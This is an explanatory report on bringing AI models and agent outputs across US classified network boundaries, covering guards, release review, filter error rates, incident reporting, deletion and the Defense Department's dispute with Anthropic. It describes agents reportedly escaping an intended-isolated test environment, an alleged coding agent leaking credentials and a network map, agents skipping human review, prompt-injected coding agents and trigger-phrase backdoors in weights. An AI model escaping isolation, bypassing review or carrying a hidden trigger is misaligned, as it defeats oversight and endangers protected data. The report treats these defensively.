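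A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical optical design, the sending side has a light transmitter but no receiver, and the receiving side has a receiver but no transmitter. A diode that sends data up to SIPRNet cannot carry a Secret file back down, even if an attacker controls the software at both ends. But a diode does not inspect the data, so it does not stop infected files.

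A guard checks the content of data moving between networks. It ends the connection from the sending network, unpacks the data, applies its rules and opens a new connection to the receiving network. It may also rebuild a document, keeping the visible text and discarding scripts and hidden fields. A two-way system should have a separate path for each direction, because a check for incoming malware does little to find outgoing secrets.

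Some cross-domain solutions display a less classified network in a window on a Secret workstation instead of moving files. They send keystrokes and mouse movements down to that network and a picture of its screen back up. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), describes these as the most widely deployed type. An analyst could use an unclassified chatbot this way, but typing a Secret question into the wrong window would spill classified information onto the unclassified network.

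Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against relying on any single device. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats cross-domain security as managing risk along the whole path data takes. For an AI agent, that path starts with the files it reads.

### The NSA's requirements

The National Security Agency (NSA) develops and maintains the government's requirements for cross-domain solutions, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. The requirements are called Raise the Bar. The software vendor Green Hills Software dates the first version to 2018, and Adam notes that the NSA updates them every year. Bachicha (2022) calls them guidelines in *Birds of a Feather*, but the Defense Department requires an exception for any device that is not on the approved list.

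The full text is on a government site that requires an official login, so the public cannot check whether it includes rules for AI-generated text. Public descriptions give the general approach. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor's guide, calls for one-way transfers, checks that nobody can bypass, and independently built filters, so that one fault does not defeat them all.

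To get on the list, a device must pass tests in an approved laboratory. The NSA also conducts or oversees attempts to break into new devices and new versions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes a guard that went through months of laboratory tests. Adam estimates that building a new device takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Agencies therefore usually do better to buy an existing one and adapt its rules.

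Each installation then needs two approvals. The local authorising official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO), and a department-wide risk committee, or a working group acting for it, separately authorises the connection. The second approval matters because a faulty link can expose people far beyond the office that requested it. The connection approval lasts up to three years. In an emergency, the working group's chair can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours. Networks for Top Secret compartmented information must also follow the intelligence community's rules. The policy dates from 2015, and the website of the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) still lists it.

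### Bringing a model to a Secret network

Military users were already working with a language model on classified networks in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) describes the model, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3. Large models are awkward to move. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, enough to fill more than 1,400 CDs.

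Suppose a company has a new version of a model that staff already use on SIPRNet. The following sequence is an illustration based on the department's general rules and ordinary security practice.

1. **The company prepares the package.** It gathers the weights, the program that runs them and the settings. It computes a hash for each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes. The company's release manager approves the package.
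2. **The mission owner's staff inspect it on an unclassified network.** They check the signature and hashes, scan for known malware, and make sure that the weights are in a format that holds only data, because some formats can run code when a program opens them. They also test the model on unclassified tasks. The authorising official decides whether the existing ATO covers the new version.
3. **The package crosses.** If it goes on discs, a designated person carries them with the authorising official's approval. If it goes through a guard, the guard checks the sender, file type, size and signature. The guard must already have approval for this kind of transfer, and a new filter for model weights would first need a laboratory assessment.
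4. **Staff on SIPRNet check it again.** They recompute the hashes, scan the files and test the model with the agent's real tools and permissions in a closed area. The mission owner then approves it for users.

Precision Federal, a contractor that advertises classified AI work, describes a similar import process, with a one-way transfer, a hash check, a scan and an entry in a classified register of models.

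Every update has to go through the same process, so users on SIPRNet may wait longer for a security fix than the company's commercial customers. Fault reports are also slow to reach the company, because an error log from SIPRNet may contain prompts classified Secret. Staff have to write an unclassified description of the fault and have it reviewed before release.

The hashes and signature show that the model is the one the company sent, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. A guard can confirm that a file contains the expected number of weights, but almost any value is valid for a weight. If someone had trained the model to give false answers whenever it read a certain phrase, the file would still pass the format, hash and malware checks. Behavioural tests might expose the problem, but only if they included that phrase or something close to it.

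### Releasing an agent's summary

Suppose an agent on SIPRNet reads Secret and unclassified reports about a foreign port and drafts an unclassified summary for a supply office on NIPRNet. The table shows one careful way to release it.

| Stage | Who approves | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts the summary | Nobody yet, so the draft stays on SIPRNet as Secret | Software records every source the agent read |
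| The analyst who requested it reviews it | The analyst | Each fact against its source and the classification guide |
| A second person reviews it | A reviewer with authority to release it | The full text, any hidden content, and what the facts reveal together |
| The guard processes it | The guard, under rules that officials approved in advance | Sender, reviewer's approval, marking, file type, size and forbidden words |
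| NIPRNet receives it | The receiving system, under its own rules | Format and recipient |

If the analyst or reviewer finds a classified fact in the draft, they must delete the fact or ask an authorized official to declassify it.

The authorising official should also check that the agent cannot skip the human review. CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, describes an older guard that can require one or two reviewers. Its human review runs on a web server, but some applications can connect through an interface that bypasses that server. An agent connected this way might send text down without human review.

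The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people cannot reliably find hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as material gets longer or arrives more often. AI agents add to both problems because they can write long summaries all day. Software can help by revealing hidden text and showing each sentence beside its source. ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, similarly argues that technology could augment human reviewers in declassification but "will never supplant" them.

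### Why free text is hard to check

A fixed-format message has a known set of fields. A ship's position report, for example, might contain an identification number, a time, a latitude, a longitude and a classification marking. A guard can confirm that the latitude is between −90 and 90 degrees, that the marking permits release, and that the message contains nothing else. Someone could still hide a little information in the last digits of the position, but not a paragraph from a war plan.

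The Air Force guard handles Word documents and PDFs as well as structured messages. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021), staff can add a filter for structured data by describing the data's format, without changing the guard's code. A format description cannot separate safe English sentences from dangerous ones. A word filter can find "SECRET" or the name of an operation, but it will miss a paraphrase that avoids those words. Code is even harder to filter because its effect depends on the data it receives and the other programs it calls.

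A summary can reveal classified information even when every sentence in it is unclassified. Suppose unclassified reports describe the condition of twelve bridges, and a Secret plan names the one that troops will cross. An analyst asks an AI agent with access to both for an unclassified summary for army engineers, and the agent describes only that bridge. Every sentence comes from an unclassified report, so a reviewer who checks each one against its source will find nothing wrong, but the choice of bridge reveals where the troops will cross.

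Older inference software could also draw classified conclusions from unclassified data, but people wrote its rules and could check them, according to a blog post from Canisius University. Nobody can list all the inferences a large language model might make.

An agency can avoid part of the problem by giving the task to an agent on NIPRNet that has never had access to the Secret plan. That agent can cover all twelve bridges, as long as the request does not single one out. If the answer must come from SIPRNet, the agency can require a form instead of free text. The port summary might need only "open" or "closed", a date and a maximum ship length. The guard can check that form strictly, but a person must still decide whether the answers are safe to release.

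### How often a good filter fails

This example uses invented numbers. Staff and agents submit 10,000 items a day for release, of which 10 contain classified content. A filter catches 99% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Items per day | Flagged | Allowed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With classified content | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Without classified content | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
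| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The filter misses about one classified item every ten days and raises about 100 false alarms a day. Only about one flagged item in eleven contains classified content, so reviewers will get used to finding nothing wrong.

Reviewers' mistakes could matter more than the filter's. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of the classified items the filter flags, about one gets out every two days, five times as many as the filter misses. A stricter filter might not help, because it would probably raise more false alarms and leave reviewers less time to check each one.

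If agents increased releases to 100,000 a day and the same share contained classified content, the filter would miss about one classified item and raise about 1,000 false alarms each day. A filter that caught 99% of copied paragraphs in tests could do much worse on paraphrases or on the summary that describes only one bridge.

### Code that moves upwards

Developers write much of the software for Secret networks on unclassified networks, where they have better tools and can use public code libraries. They increasingly use AI coding agents there. A prompt injection in a library's documentation could lead an agent to add a flaw to a program. If the program is later moved to SIPRNet, the attacker would have influenced a Secret network without connecting to it.

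This risk may grow as the Department of War reuses more code. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September, promotes reuse to deliver software faster. Reuse can improve security, because more people examine the same code and a fix can help many systems, but a bad change can also spread to many networks.

Reviewers and scanning tools are good at finding problems that are visible in the code, such as passwords, libraries with known flaws, missing permission checks and connections to unexpected addresses. They can also notice changes unrelated to the task. If a developer asked an agent to correct a date format and it also edited the log-in code, a reviewer should ask why.

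Review is much weaker against a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a length check that is wrong by one. It can also miss code that becomes harmful only under certain conditions. A program might behave normally until it finds a server name that exists only on SIPRNet, so tests on the unclassified network would never trigger the harmful part. No tool can predict everything that every program will do. Reviewers may also see only the source code, while the harmful change is in a library or the build tools.

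An agency can reduce these risks by sending the source code to SIPRNet and building the program there with trusted tools. Staff can compare the code with the reviewed version, test it again and give the program only the permissions it needs. This doesn't prove that the program is safe, but it limits what a missed flaw could do. Malicious code on SIPRNet has no route to the internet, but it can still delete or alter data, or hide information in documents that people later release.

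### The July 2026 isolation failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an environment the company had meant to isolate and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes security specialist Joshua Saxe as saying that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the environment.

The case shows that a plan to isolate a system is poor evidence that the system is isolated. It does not show that an agent can cross a true air gap, because the test environment had a route to the internet. On a network with no outside connection, an agent would need some other route, such as a cross-domain guard, a disc or a person. Before approving an agent for SIPRNet, an official should have testers list every physical and logical connection and try to get data out through each one.

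Guards run their own software, which may have undiscovered flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cites AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses as one reason for its new cross-domain guidance, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. An agent that can find and combine software flaws should not be able to reach a guard's administrative controls. Instead, it can place a draft in a folder for human review, and separate software can submit the approved version to the guard.

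## Handling an incident: reporting, containment and clean-up

Permissions, labels and network boundaries sometimes fail, and people sometimes bypass them. An agency then has to stop the leak, tell the right people in time and remove the data from wherever it went. This is much harder when an AI agent has been reading, writing and sending data for weeks than when a person has sent known files to one place.

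### The reported uploads to ChatGPT

In summer 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, reportedly uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico first reported the upload on 27 January 2026, citing officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that none of the documents was classified, but that they were marked "for official use only", an older label that the CUI programme is meant to replace. Security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August. Senior officials reviewed the possible harm, but their conclusions are not public.

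CISA has confirmed only part of this. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but CISA's spokesperson told MeriTalk reporter Hansen that Gottumukkala had permission to use it for a short time "with DHS controls in place". Permission to use a chatbot does not by itself allow someone to upload restricted documents to it. CISA also says he last used it in mid-July, before the reported alerts. Both dates could be right if the sensors flagged the uploads late, but the public accounts do not include the logs needed to check this.

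Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for a list of the documents and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. With a list of files and the name of the account, DHS could ask OpenAI what it had kept. It would be harder to find out whether OpenAI had already trained a model on the files, which the terms of a public chatbot may allow.

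### The reported agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that unnamed sources alleged a contractor employed by the consulting company Accenture had connected a Defense Department system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the system holds CUI, runs on NIPRNet and serves several intelligence agencies. The contractor allegedly gave the agent a personal login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. With that login, the agent had administrator rights and could bypass the usual sign-in checks.

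The agent also needed the internet for its work, and in using it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site but wrote that NIST had identified it as high risk, because a flaw there could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026). WIRED's sources also alleged that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government.

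Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. When pressed, it did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had happened. The denial could therefore mean that the agent was never connected, that no data left, or that the events created no duty to report. The Defense Department declined to comment, saying it does not discuss the state of its networks.

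The access, the data transfer, the two-month period and the failure to report all remain allegations. The other outlets relied on WIRED's article, so they add no independent evidence. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), notes that a source did not know whether the website had kept the data, and that WIRED had no evidence of anyone entering a classified system.

If the account is accurate, several ordinary safeguards were missing or failed. The table lists measures that could have stopped or revealed each reported step.

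| Reported step | Could have stopped it | Could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor linked a personal AI account to the system | Computers that run only approved software, and a gateway that blocks unapproved AI services | Repeated traffic to Anthropic's servers |
| The contractor gave the agent a personal login | A login that needs a physical card for each session, and a separate account for any approved agent | Sessions that run all night or work faster than a person could |
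| The agent had administrative access | Least privilege | Alerts when an account uses unusual rights |
| The agent deployed code and created servers | Approval by a second person | A daily comparison of changes with approved requests |
| The agent sent credentials and a network map to a website | A list of permitted destinations | A scan of outgoing data for passwords and keys |
| The agent ran for two months | Credentials that expire quickly | Regular review of the logs |
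| Accenture did not at first report the incident | A way for its staff to alert the department directly | The department's own network monitoring |

The list of permitted destinations is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it works even when a contractor ignores the rules. It needs upkeep, since coding agents legitimately need to contact code libraries and documentation sites. The agent must also be unable to alter the list, so an account that administers servers should not be able to change the gateway. Scanning outgoing data is less dependable, because most web traffic is encrypted and the gateway has to decrypt it first.

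Slow detection is not unique to AI. *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that unauthorised users had access to sensitive Pentagon personnel records for about nine months before anyone discovered the breach. But an agent with administrative access can do far more in two months than a person who has to read each file.

Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that an attacker with the leaked credentials could plant a backdoor in a tool that developers later move to a classified network. 凤凰网 notes that Williams was describing a possibility, not something that had happened.

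### When a leak by an agent counts as an incident

Under the federal definition, which FedRAMP also uses, an incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority. A violation of a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy is also an incident, as is an imminent threat of one. The definition does not require an attacker, bad intent or proof of harm. An agent causes an incident if it attaches the wrong thread to an email or summarises an investigator's file for a colleague who has no right to see it. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to a government system has broken policy even if no data leaves.

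It is less clear whether a prompt injection that the software blocks should count as an incident. Agencies would overwhelm their security staff if they treated every hostile email as one. It makes sense to record every blocked injection and to escalate any that got past one safeguard before another stopped it.

Reporting rules often define an incident more narrowly. Under the new FedRAMP rules, a cloud provider must report an incident if it has compromised, or probably will compromise, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the old rules also covered losses that were only possible. If an agency's badly chosen connector sends CUI to the wrong company, the provider may see only a normal request, so the agency has to detect and report the leak itself.

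The federal procurement council's proposed CUI rule defines an incident as the unauthorised disclosure, improper modification or destruction of CUI, or unauthorised access to the system that holds it. An earlier draft also covered suspected incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Leaving out suspected incidents reduces false reports, but it could reward poor record-keeping. A contractor whose agent left no logs might know only that the agent could have sent a file somewhere, and conclude that it had nothing to report.

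An agent on NIPRNet that loads a Secret paragraph into its context spreads the spill, even if no one reads the agent's output.

### Reporting deadlines

Different clocks apply to the company that runs a service, the contractor that uses it and the agency that owns the data.

| Who reports | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | 72 hours after discovery | Defense Department |
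| FedRAMP provider, new rules | 15 minutes to one business day | FedRAMP and affected agencies |
| FedRAMP provider, old rules | One hour | FedRAMP and affected agencies |
| Civilian agency | One hour after its security team identifies the incident | CISA |
| Civilian agency, major incident | Seven days, in addition to the report to CISA | Congress |
| Anyone who knows of a possible leak of classified information | Immediately | The agency's designated security official |

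DFARS 252.204-7012, the contract clause that governs how defence contractors protect controlled unclassified information, also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It stayed in force when the department suspended outside assessments of contractors in July 2026. A separate clause requires incident reports from companies that sell cloud services to the department, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Urges Quick Cyber Incident Reports from Defense Contractors*.

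The 72-hour clause applies less clearly to the alleged NIPRNet incident than some coverage suggests. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED relied on a June 2026 Federal Register document when it stated that federal contractors must report within 72 hours. However, the procurement council's CUI rule of that month was only a proposal. PolicyRisk's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026) summarises the binding DFARS clause as covering incidents that affect a contractor's own covered systems, defence information or critical support to the military. Accenture could argue that the incident, if it happened, affected the department's system and not its own. The department could answer that defence information was at risk, or point to other terms in the contract. *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), from Taiwan's 商傳媒, notes that nobody has publicly established whether the clause applied or whether Accenture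 breached it.

FedRAMP's new deadlines depend on the service's certification class and on a severity rating from N1, for minimal effects on customers, to N5, for debilitating ones. The 15-minute limit applies to incidents rated N3 or higher in Class D services. For an N1 incident in a Class A or B service, the provider has one business day to report. Providers must then send updates at intervals that range from three hours to one business day, and the deadline for the final report ranges from three hours to three business days after recovery. These rules already apply to new 20x certifications, but most older ones can stay on the one-hour rule until January 2027 or later. An agency should ask each provider which deadlines it follows.

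FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) recommends that Class A providers notify affected parties, but FedRAMP requires Class C providers to do so. Providers also have to judge how severe an incident is, though they may not know what an agency's employees type into an assistant. The same fault could expose press releases at one agency and investigative files at another. Agencies can help by telling the provider in advance how sensitive their prompts are.

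A short deadline is useful only if providers meet it, and FedRAMP acknowledges in *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) that most cloud providers were not properly following the older procedures.

The one-hour limit for civilian agencies comes from CISA's notification guidelines, and the seven-day limit comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The seven-day limit applies to major incidents, such as those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or public confidence. Federal regulations require incidents involving classified information to be reported "immediately", but set no number of hours. The agency must then start a prompt inquiry and, if another agency originally classified the information, tell that agency.

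The rules for contractors may change soon. Under the June proposal, civilian contractors that handle CUI would also have 72 hours to report incidents, and subcontractors would report directly to the government. An earlier version allowed eight hours, but the procurement council extended the limit, partly to make first reports more accurate. Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a separate cyber-incident rule that also had an eight-hour limit when it was proposed. The government had scheduled the final version for September 2026. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for the Defense Department's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

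A contractor who finds that an agent has leaked credentials should call the system's owner at once and send the formal report later. Seventy-two hours is a reasonable time to prepare a careful written report, but a stolen password needs to be disabled much sooner. Reporting deadlines do not make up for slow discovery, because they start to run only when someone notices the incident. Even a prompt report would not have shortened the two months during which the agent allegedly ran on NIPRNet.

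### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Administrators should first cut the agent's network connections and suspend it. They should avoid wiping the machine, because its working memory may hold keys, instructions or text that explain what happened. They also have to stop scheduled tasks, any other agents that the first one started, and any servers it created. On NIPRNet, closing the contractor's Claude Code session would not have removed software that the agent had already deployed.

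An incident is harder to handle when it involves a contractor's personal Anthropic account. The department can block the account's traffic and disable the contractor's government login, but it cannot administer the account itself, so it needs the cooperation of the contractor or Anthropic, or a legal order.

Next, administrators revoke every credential the agent could read, including those it never used. Changing a password may leave open sessions and access tokens working, so administrators have to cancel these separately. If the agent had administrative rights, they should also look for accounts, keys and permissions it created. They should do all this from a machine the agent could not reach, or the new passwords may leak too.

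Revoking leaked credentials matters more than removing the leaked text, because copies can survive removal but are harmless once the credentials stop working. In a different case in 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a CISA contractor had put credentials in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after turning off the site's protection against publishing secrets. The repository dated from November 2025. Taking it down did not erase the copies, since outside experts were able to review the archive. CISA acknowledged the leak and said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

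The department cannot revoke a leaked network map. If it confirmed that one had left NIPRNet, it would have to assume that an adversary might have the map, check the systems shown on it for intruders, and perhaps move or rename the most important ones.

### Preserving records and tracing copies

Investigators need to save the evidence before anyone starts deleting anything. Useful records include the agent's prompts and outputs, its tool calls, network traffic logs, code changes and the settings at the time. The defence clause requires contractors to keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting. The June proposal has the same minimum and would also require contractors to list the CUI that someone accessed or could have accessed, build a timeline of user activity and identify the method of access.

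AI services can make it harder to establish what happened. A provider may delete its logs automatically after a few weeks, so the agency should ask it on the first day to keep them. The contractor or employee should not clear the chat history, even if doing so seems helpful. Investigators cannot rely on repeating the task, because the model may respond differently the second time and the provider may have replaced it. They also still need the logs if the agent explains its actions, since its explanation can be wrong.

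Suppose someone mistakenly emails a Secret paragraph to a supply officer on NIPRNet, and the officer's agent reads the email before anyone notices. The agent summarises the thread for three colleagues and saves a note about it. Deleting the original email would still leave the summary and the note, the paragraph in the email system's index, and both the paragraph and the summary in the AI provider's logs.

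Investigators can search for the exact paragraph or use a hash to find identical files, but both methods miss paraphrases. Records of what the agent read and when are more useful. Everything the agent wrote after loading the email, until its context was next cleared, could contain the secret. That includes its memory notes and its messages to other agents, so investigators have to repeat the search wherever those went. If the records are missing, the agency may have to treat all the agent's output from that period as Secret until someone has reviewed it.

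Notification should start during this work and must not spread the secret further. A report on an unclassified system should not repeat the paragraph. The AI provider's staff may have no clearance, so the agency should give them the account name, times and file identifiers rather than describe the content. Recipients need clear instructions not to open, forward or search for the material, particularly with an AI assistant that might copy it again.

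### What deletion can be verified

Deletion comes last, after the agency has secured an evidence copy on a system approved for the data. The strength of the proof of deletion depends mostly on who controls the storage.

| Where the data is | How to remove it | What the agency can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own disks | Erase them by an approved method, or destroy them | Staff can check or witness the result |
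| Encrypted storage whose key only the agency holds | Destroy every copy of the key | The data is unreadable, if no decrypted copy exists elsewhere |
| A search index | Delete the passages and the numbers that represent them, or rebuild the index from clean documents | Staff can inspect the new index and its backups |
| An agent's memory | Delete every note written since the exposure | Staff can check the store, if the product lets them read it |
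| An AI provider's logs and backups | Ask the provider to delete them | Usually only the provider's written confirmation, or an auditor's |
| An unknown outside website | Ask its operator | Nothing reliable |
| A model's weights | Discard the model and return to an earlier version | Which version is running |

Deleting the readable passages from a search index is not enough, because someone with the right tools can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from the numbers the index stores to represent it. Rebuilding the index is safer than removing single entries, provided that the spilled file is no longer in the source folder. Deleting only the notes in an agent's memory that mention the secret by name is unreliable, because the agent may have described it in other words. Deleting all the recent notes is less convenient for users but avoids having to guess which ones reveal the secret.

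A provider's confirmation of deletion should cover live logs, backups, copies kept for safety review and any outside company that received telemetry. Backups may last for weeks after the main copy is deleted, so the provider should give a date by which the last one expires. An agency that negotiated these terms before the incident is in a much better position than one whose employee used a personal account.

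Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so the agency should first find out whether the provider used the spilled data for training. A model whose training finished before the spill cannot have learned the secret, and the agency can use a dated hash of the weights to prove that the same version is still running. This is one of the few firm assurances available, and it takes very little effort to obtain.

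If training did include the data, the provider could retrain from a version of the model saved beforehand. If the agency's data went only into a small add-on to the main model, the provider could delete the add-on instead. Other methods need less computing and adjust the existing weights so that the model no longer produces the text. Testers can check whether it still does, but a secret that doesn't appear in the answers to 10,000 test questions may appear in the answer to another. A test question that contains the secret also creates a new copy in the provider's logs, so testers should run these tests only on a system approved for the spilled data.

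A government-owned model that was trained on Secret text can stay in use on a Secret network, for users who are allowed to see that text. A public chatbot cannot be restricted in this way, so if its owner will not retrain it, the agency must assume that the secret may come out and must change the plans, sources or systems that depend on it.

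## Who decides, who oversees and who is responsible

In ordinary cases, the authorising official has most of the authority to shut an AI agent down after a leak and most of the responsibility for having approved it. In 2026, however, the president, the defense secretary and the courts made some of the biggest decisions about AI on government networks.

### The officials who sign and the officials above them

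| Decision | Civilian agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Chief information officer for security, Chief Digital and AI Office for AI |
| Shared AI products | General Services Administration (GSA) | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Assessment of cloud services | FedRAMP, part of GSA | DISA, building on FedRAMP |
| Risk of one system | The agency's authorising official | The component's authorising official |

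OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as human oversight and testing before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. An assistant that only searches files and drafts emails may not be subject to these practices, even if it regularly reads controlled unclassified information (CUI). A chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing, although the same official is supposed to promote AI in the agency. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent.

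Both memoranda exempt AI that is part of a national security system. The exemption depends on what a system does, so it covers military command software on an unclassified network as well as classified systems. The NSA's director is the national manager for these systems and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them.

A president can override all these officials. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. GSA removed Claude from its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. A day later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled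 that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out the president's order.

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office may now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. A component that refuses must justify the refusal within seven days to Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering. A valid purpose resembles a need to know, but the decision about access shifts from the office that owns the data towards one whose job is to get the data used.

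### The January 2026 strategy

That rule comes from the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the AI office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a "primary procurement criterion". By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

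Thirty days is enough for thousands of automated tests but leaves little time for skilled testers to study a model's weaknesses, for the company to fix them and for the testers to try again. On a Secret network, the thirty days also have to cover moving the model across the boundary. Hegseth accepted this trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

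He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under Michael's office, that can waive "non-statutory" requirements. He included authorisations to operate (ATOs) and testing among the areas where obstacles should be removed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

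The board's power may be very broad. It could probably waive parts of the Risk Management Framework, DISA's impact-level rules and the limits on removable media, because these are all department policies. It cannot waive a statute, and it should not be able to waive the need-to-know rule for classified information, which comes from a presidential order that the department cannot change.

Some waivers would do no harm, such as letting the Navy skip a test the Army has already run on the same system, but waiving the tests for a new connector would be much riskier. The authorising official should insist that any waiver be in writing, name the person who granted it and become part of the ATO. Otherwise the official may have to answer for a risk that somebody else accepted.

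The strategy's measures of success also favour speed. Project leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on usage and effect on the mission. Hegseth did not order an equivalent measure of leaks or security incidents.

### Whether speed helps security

Supporters of fast adoption argue that delay also creates security risks, because employees who lack an approved tool will use an unapproved one. If CISA's acting director uploaded material to public ChatGPT, as reported, then even senior security officials may prefer a commercial product. Older models can also be a danger, because newer ones are much better at resisting prompt injection.

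The opposing argument is that approved tools make people careless. Michael Cody argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that convenience weakens security discipline as people paste text, upload files and save projects every day. He cites research showing that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires. Military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on a video game's forums to win arguments about weapons, and Cody expects some of GenAI.mil's users to become similarly relaxed. He doubts that training can prevent this across millions of interactions, and warns that allies may become less willing to share intelligence.

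Neither side has offered figures on how often people leak data with and without an approved tool. The department could compare traffic to unapproved AI services before and after GenAI.mil opened, and publish the number of spills per thousand users. Until then, the argument about unapproved tools is fairly persuasive for a basic chatbot, which replaces what employees would otherwise use at home. It is much weaker for an agent with access to a mailbox and a personnel database, because employees can't easily get such an agent from a public website. Approving one therefore creates a new risk as well as replacing an old one.

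### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about how much control a company keeps over a model after delivering it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was authorised for IL4 and IL5. Anthropic's terms for defence customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

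During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Hegseth's January strategy then required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Defense One (2026) interprets this requirement as holding AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, arguing that Claude could not yet perform these uses safely and reliably. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

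Michael was concerned that a vendor could interfere with a military operation. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic described this as a routine question, but Michael took it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he feared the software might fail or refuse a request in the next operation, with no alternative supplier. Michael also said that Anthropic wanted the department to call in real time to ask for an exception to the company's limits.

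Anthropic answered that it could not interfere. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, or see the department's prompts. The defence version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The limits on use were purely contractual.

In court, the government later shifted its argument from live interference to the risk that Anthropic might send a "poisoned" new version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted the company.

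Hegseth had used two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, designation set aside | 25 September 2026, designation upheld by two votes to one |
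| Main reason | Unlawful retaliation for criticising the government, with no evidence of sabotage | Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |

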